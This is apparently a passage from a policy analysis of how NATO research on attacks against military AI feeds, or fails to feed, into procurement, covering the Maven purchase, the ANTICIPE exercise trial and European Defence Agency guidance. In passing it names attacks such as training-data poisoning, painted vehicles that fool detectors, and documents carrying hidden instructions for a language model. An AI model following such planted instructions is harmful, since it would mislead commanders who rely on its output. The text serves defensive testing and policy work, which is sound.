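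More recently, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worked with the Office of the Chief Scientist on a study of how opponents might counter military AI and what this means for NATO's doctrine and strategy. The resulting report, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), draws on published documents, interviews, a closed workshop and scenarios. It covers poisoned training data, stolen model weights, deceived sensors, and physical attacks on data centres and cables.

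Kunertova argues that AI does not create vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, although the consequences can be greater once commanders depend on it. If she is right, buyers can largely extend their current security rules, such as controls on who may alter software. Those rules work well against poisoning and theft but less well against a vehicle painted to fool a detector, because the enemy never touches the computer and the camera works as designed. A buyer who relied on ordinary cyber security alone could approve a detector that a few square metres of paint would defeat.

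Her seven recommendations include better AI training for commanders, rehearsed backup systems and a code of conduct for dealing with technology companies. None of them is a specific test that a system must pass before NATO buys it. One is to put military objectives ahead of abstract benchmarks, which supports testing against attacks that a real opponent could carry out. Another is for NATO to show that it is resilient while hiding how its sensitive AI systems work, without weakening accountability inside the alliance. If NATO does this, outsiders will find even less evidence of whether STO findings influenced those systems.

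The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. An STO scientist could describe a weakness at such a meeting, and a policy officer could include it in a doctrine paper a year later without citing the source.

### The purchase of the Maven Smart System

NATO can buy AI so quickly that research may have little time to influence the purchase. Its most prominent AI purchase so far is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. The system gives the staff of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, a shared picture assembled from many sources, and uses machine learning and language models to help them analyse it. The NATO Communications and Information Agency completed the purchase in March 2025, only six months after the requirement was stated, according to NATO.

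NATO's announcement described what the system does and how quickly the agency had bought it, but gave no results of robustness or attack tests and cited no STO work. These omissions are weak evidence about what NATO did internally, since press releases seldom describe testing and a list of weaknesses in a command system would be secret. The supplier's American customers had also used versions of Maven for years, so NATO may have relied on their tests.

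The requirement was written in September 2024, which left no time to commission an STO group, since a group takes three years. When the purchase was completed, IST-215 and IST-221 were at most 15 months old and the symposium in McLean was still seven months away. The buyers could have used only older results, such as the symposium paper by de Marchi and colleagues, or unpublished work from the exploratory team on threats.

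When a purchase has to be fast, the buyer needs reports that already exist and are easy to find and use. A procurement officer with six months cannot turn a review of robustness metrics into an acceptance test, so a ready-made test plan would be far more useful. For a system like Maven, the plan might include false reports planted among real ones, documents with hidden instructions for the language model, and images of painted vehicles, each with a minimum score and a description of how to measure it.

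The contract would also have to cover updates after delivery. Suppliers of AI software update their models often, sometimes several times a year. If an update replaces the model, the original test results no longer apply. The buyer needs the right to repeat the attack tests after each major change, and people able to run them. An STO group could write such a clause, but NATO's agency would have to negotiate and pay for it.

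### From an exercise to a contract

IST-192 came closer to military users than any other STO group on AI described so far. Its subject was ANTICIPE, a prototype that helps a headquarters manage the commander's critical information requirements, the short list of facts a commander must know to make a decision. One item might be whether an enemy bridging unit has left its depot. Staff normally search incoming reports for these facts. ANTICIPE automates part of this work, using information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

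The innovation branch of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops future concepts and capabilities, sponsored the trial. The trial was meant to inform the branch's continuing work on decision-making and command, according to *Human Considerations in Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control* (2023), a NATO Allied Command Transformation fact sheet written before the event. It was to take place during STEADFAST JUPITER 2023, an exercise in collective defence against an opponent of similar strength. The command planned seven experiments for the exercise, including ANTICIPE (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023).

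Researchers tested ANTICIPE, an AI-based decision aid, during NATO's exercise STEADFAST JUPITER 2023. Nearly 7,000 people took part over ten days in October 2023, and 24 headquarters and other units trained in the exercise, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST JUPITER 2023 Concludes* (2023). NATO STO describes ANTICIPE as the first AI-based decision aid tested in a NATO exercise of this kind. The researchers studied how far operators trusted ANTICIPE, how well they understood the situation, how they worked with the tool and how much mental effort they needed.

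The STO credits the prototype with showing how AI can speed up decisions, but its summary gives no figure for the time saved. This is hard to measure in an exercise because the same headquarters cannot go through the same ten days both with and without the tool. Fast decisions may be due to the tool, an experienced commander or a light workload.

The published aims do not include trying to deceive the tool. This would have been a natural addition at little extra cost, because an exercise already has people who play the enemy and write false messages. They could plant 50 false reports designed to mislead the software and record how many changed the information that reached the commander. If the tool passed on 20 and the staff rejected 15 of those, the attack would have succeeded five times in 50. Such a trial would test the software and the staff together.

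The ANTICIPE trial fed into concept and capability work, which comes before procurement. Before the software could enter service, a command would still have had to state a formal requirement, nations would have had to agree on money, and an agency would have had to choose a supplier. Someone would then have had to connect it to secure networks and maintain it for years. No purchase of ANTICIPE is publicly known. Seventeen months after the exercise, NATO bought Maven, a commercial product that also supports decisions in its headquarters. Lessons from ANTICIPE may have influenced what NATO asked for, but no public document connects the two.

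MSG-195, an STO project outside AI security, got further towards acquisition. It developed a way for nations to use military simulations over a network on demand, much as companies rent computing power, advanced the relevant standards, and demonstrated the arrangement in realistic military settings. NATO STO reports that various international acquisition programmes have adopted the project's results, but does not name them. A programme that buys simulators can write such standards into its tender, and suppliers who want to connect to other nations' simulators have a reason to follow them.

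Programme managers are less willing to adopt research on attacks. It gives them another test that the system may fail, which can delay delivery and raise costs, while the benefit appears only if an enemy tries the attack. They are easier to persuade after an attack has succeeded somewhere, or when a rule requires the test.

### National programmes

The national route is probably the most important, because nations buy most of the alliance's equipment and pay the scientists in STO groups. It is also the hardest to trace. A government scientist may spend three years in a group, return to a laboratory that advises on procurement, and suggest a change to a test plan in an internal meeting. The finding would then have reached an acquisition programme without leaving a public record.

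National rules on AI are the most visible place to look for the findings' influence. In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers how the ministry's organizations develop and use AI throughout a system's life. The directive has no established link to an STO report. A link to the work of IST-215 or IST-221 would be surprising, since both groups had been running for less than a year when it was published.

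In 2012, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons that required tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. This requirement cannot have come from IST-163, which began six years later, or from IST-169, which followed it. A general rule that systems must withstand an opponent is therefore not evidence of STO influence. Better evidence would be detailed test guidance that includes, for example, the methods, attack strengths or definitions that a particular STO group chose.

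Shared wording linked the paper by de Marchi and colleagues to IST-169, and it could also link an STO report to a national test manual, even if the manual has no references. But similar wording can have a common source. The exploratory team on threats used the ATLAS catalogue from MITRE, which also advises the American government. If an American test guide and an STO report contain the same list of attacks, the list in both may come from MITRE.

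It is also hard to decide what counts as influence. Suppose four nations each contribute a quarter of a group's research, and one of them later uses some of it in a contract. The STO made a difference only if the nation used the other nations' research, or if criticism from colleagues in the group improved its own. Otherwise, the nation would have had the same research anyway.

### The European Defence Agency's approach

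The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI is aimed more directly at buyers than the STO work on attacks. It proposes an acquisition process that includes evaluating the risks that remain after protective measures. It also covers model deception among the effects of AI on defence systems. Its recommendations include a European repository of AI risks, a management plan for AI standards in defence, and requirements for the infrastructure nations use to test AI systems.

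People from the agency, the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, universities and large suppliers such as Airbus, Thales, MBDA and Indra wrote the proposals. Suppliers know which tests they can run at a reasonable price, so their involvement makes the proposals more practical. It also gives companies a say in the tests their own products will have to pass. A ministry that adopted the process would be wise to have its own scientists choose the attacks.

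The first draft of the white paper dates from October 2024. The working group submitted it to the ministries for approval in December, and the agency published it in May 2025. This took seven months, compared with up to 14 for the special issue from the McLean symposium. The comparison slightly favours the white paper, because it reports the working group's views and does not have to present new experiments.

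The white paper is no more binding than an STO report. The agency offers it for consideration, and ministries may use it as a reference for later research. A national programme would still have to turn the proposed process into its own rules. The white paper's main advantage is that a procurement officer can find the relevant part from the table of contents, whereas it isn't clear from the title of an STO report on adversarial attacks that the report may contain something useful for a contract.

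Most European Union countries are also members of NATO, so their defence ministries can draw on both the STO and the European Defence Agency. A Dutch or Italian ministry might learn about an attack from its scientist in an STO group, then cite the agency's white paper when it requires a test, because the white paper has a chapter on acquisition. The agency would then get the credit for knowledge that came from the STO.

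### Do the reports stay on the shelf?

Collaborative defence research is often criticised because its reports go unused. Some STO participants have seen this problem. One aim of HFM-369, a workshop on training military leaders, was to validate the findings of an earlier technical report. According to NATO STO, the workshop's recommendations included a more digestible version of that report. The board also made timely exploitation a strategic objective, which suggests that it saw room for improvement. Fewer people can act on a report when secrecy limits who can read it.

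Defenders of the system reply that the groups influence acquisition through the people who take part. They argue that an engineer who has spent three years comparing attacks with colleagues from other countries will ask a supplier better questions, even though nobody cites a technical report in such meetings. They can also point out that nations fund this work voluntarily, so a ministry that got nothing from its scientists' work in STO groups could stop sending them.

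That argument has some merit, but ministries may have other reasons to value the groups, even if the findings don't change what anyone buys. Membership lets a nation see what its allies are working on and maintain contacts, and it costs little compared with a weapons programme.

The missing citations do not settle whether STO reports influence national rules. Suppose that a rule influenced by an STO report cites it one time in five, and that a researcher checks ten rules. The chance of finding no citations would be about 11% if STO reports had influenced all ten rules, and 51% if they had influenced three. Finding none would therefore count against the claim that STO work shapes most national rules, but it would be almost no evidence about whether it shapes a few.

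Influence through people also weakens when they change jobs. If a nation's only member in the group has a 15% chance each year of moving to unrelated work, the chance that they are still in place when a purchase begins five years later is about 44%. A second member would raise the chance that at least one remains to about 69%, if the two decide independently. Nations that sent nobody, usually the majority, have only the report, so a readable summary and a test plan matter most for them.

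The STO could settle part of this dispute with little effort, because every nation already has a coordinator for STO work. Two years after each report, it could ask the coordinators whether any office had used the report, for what purpose, and what the office would have done without it. An answer such as "we added an attack test to a contract" could be public even if the test and the contract were secret. The STO would also have to publish how many coordinators replied that nobody had used the report, so that the results didn't show only successes.
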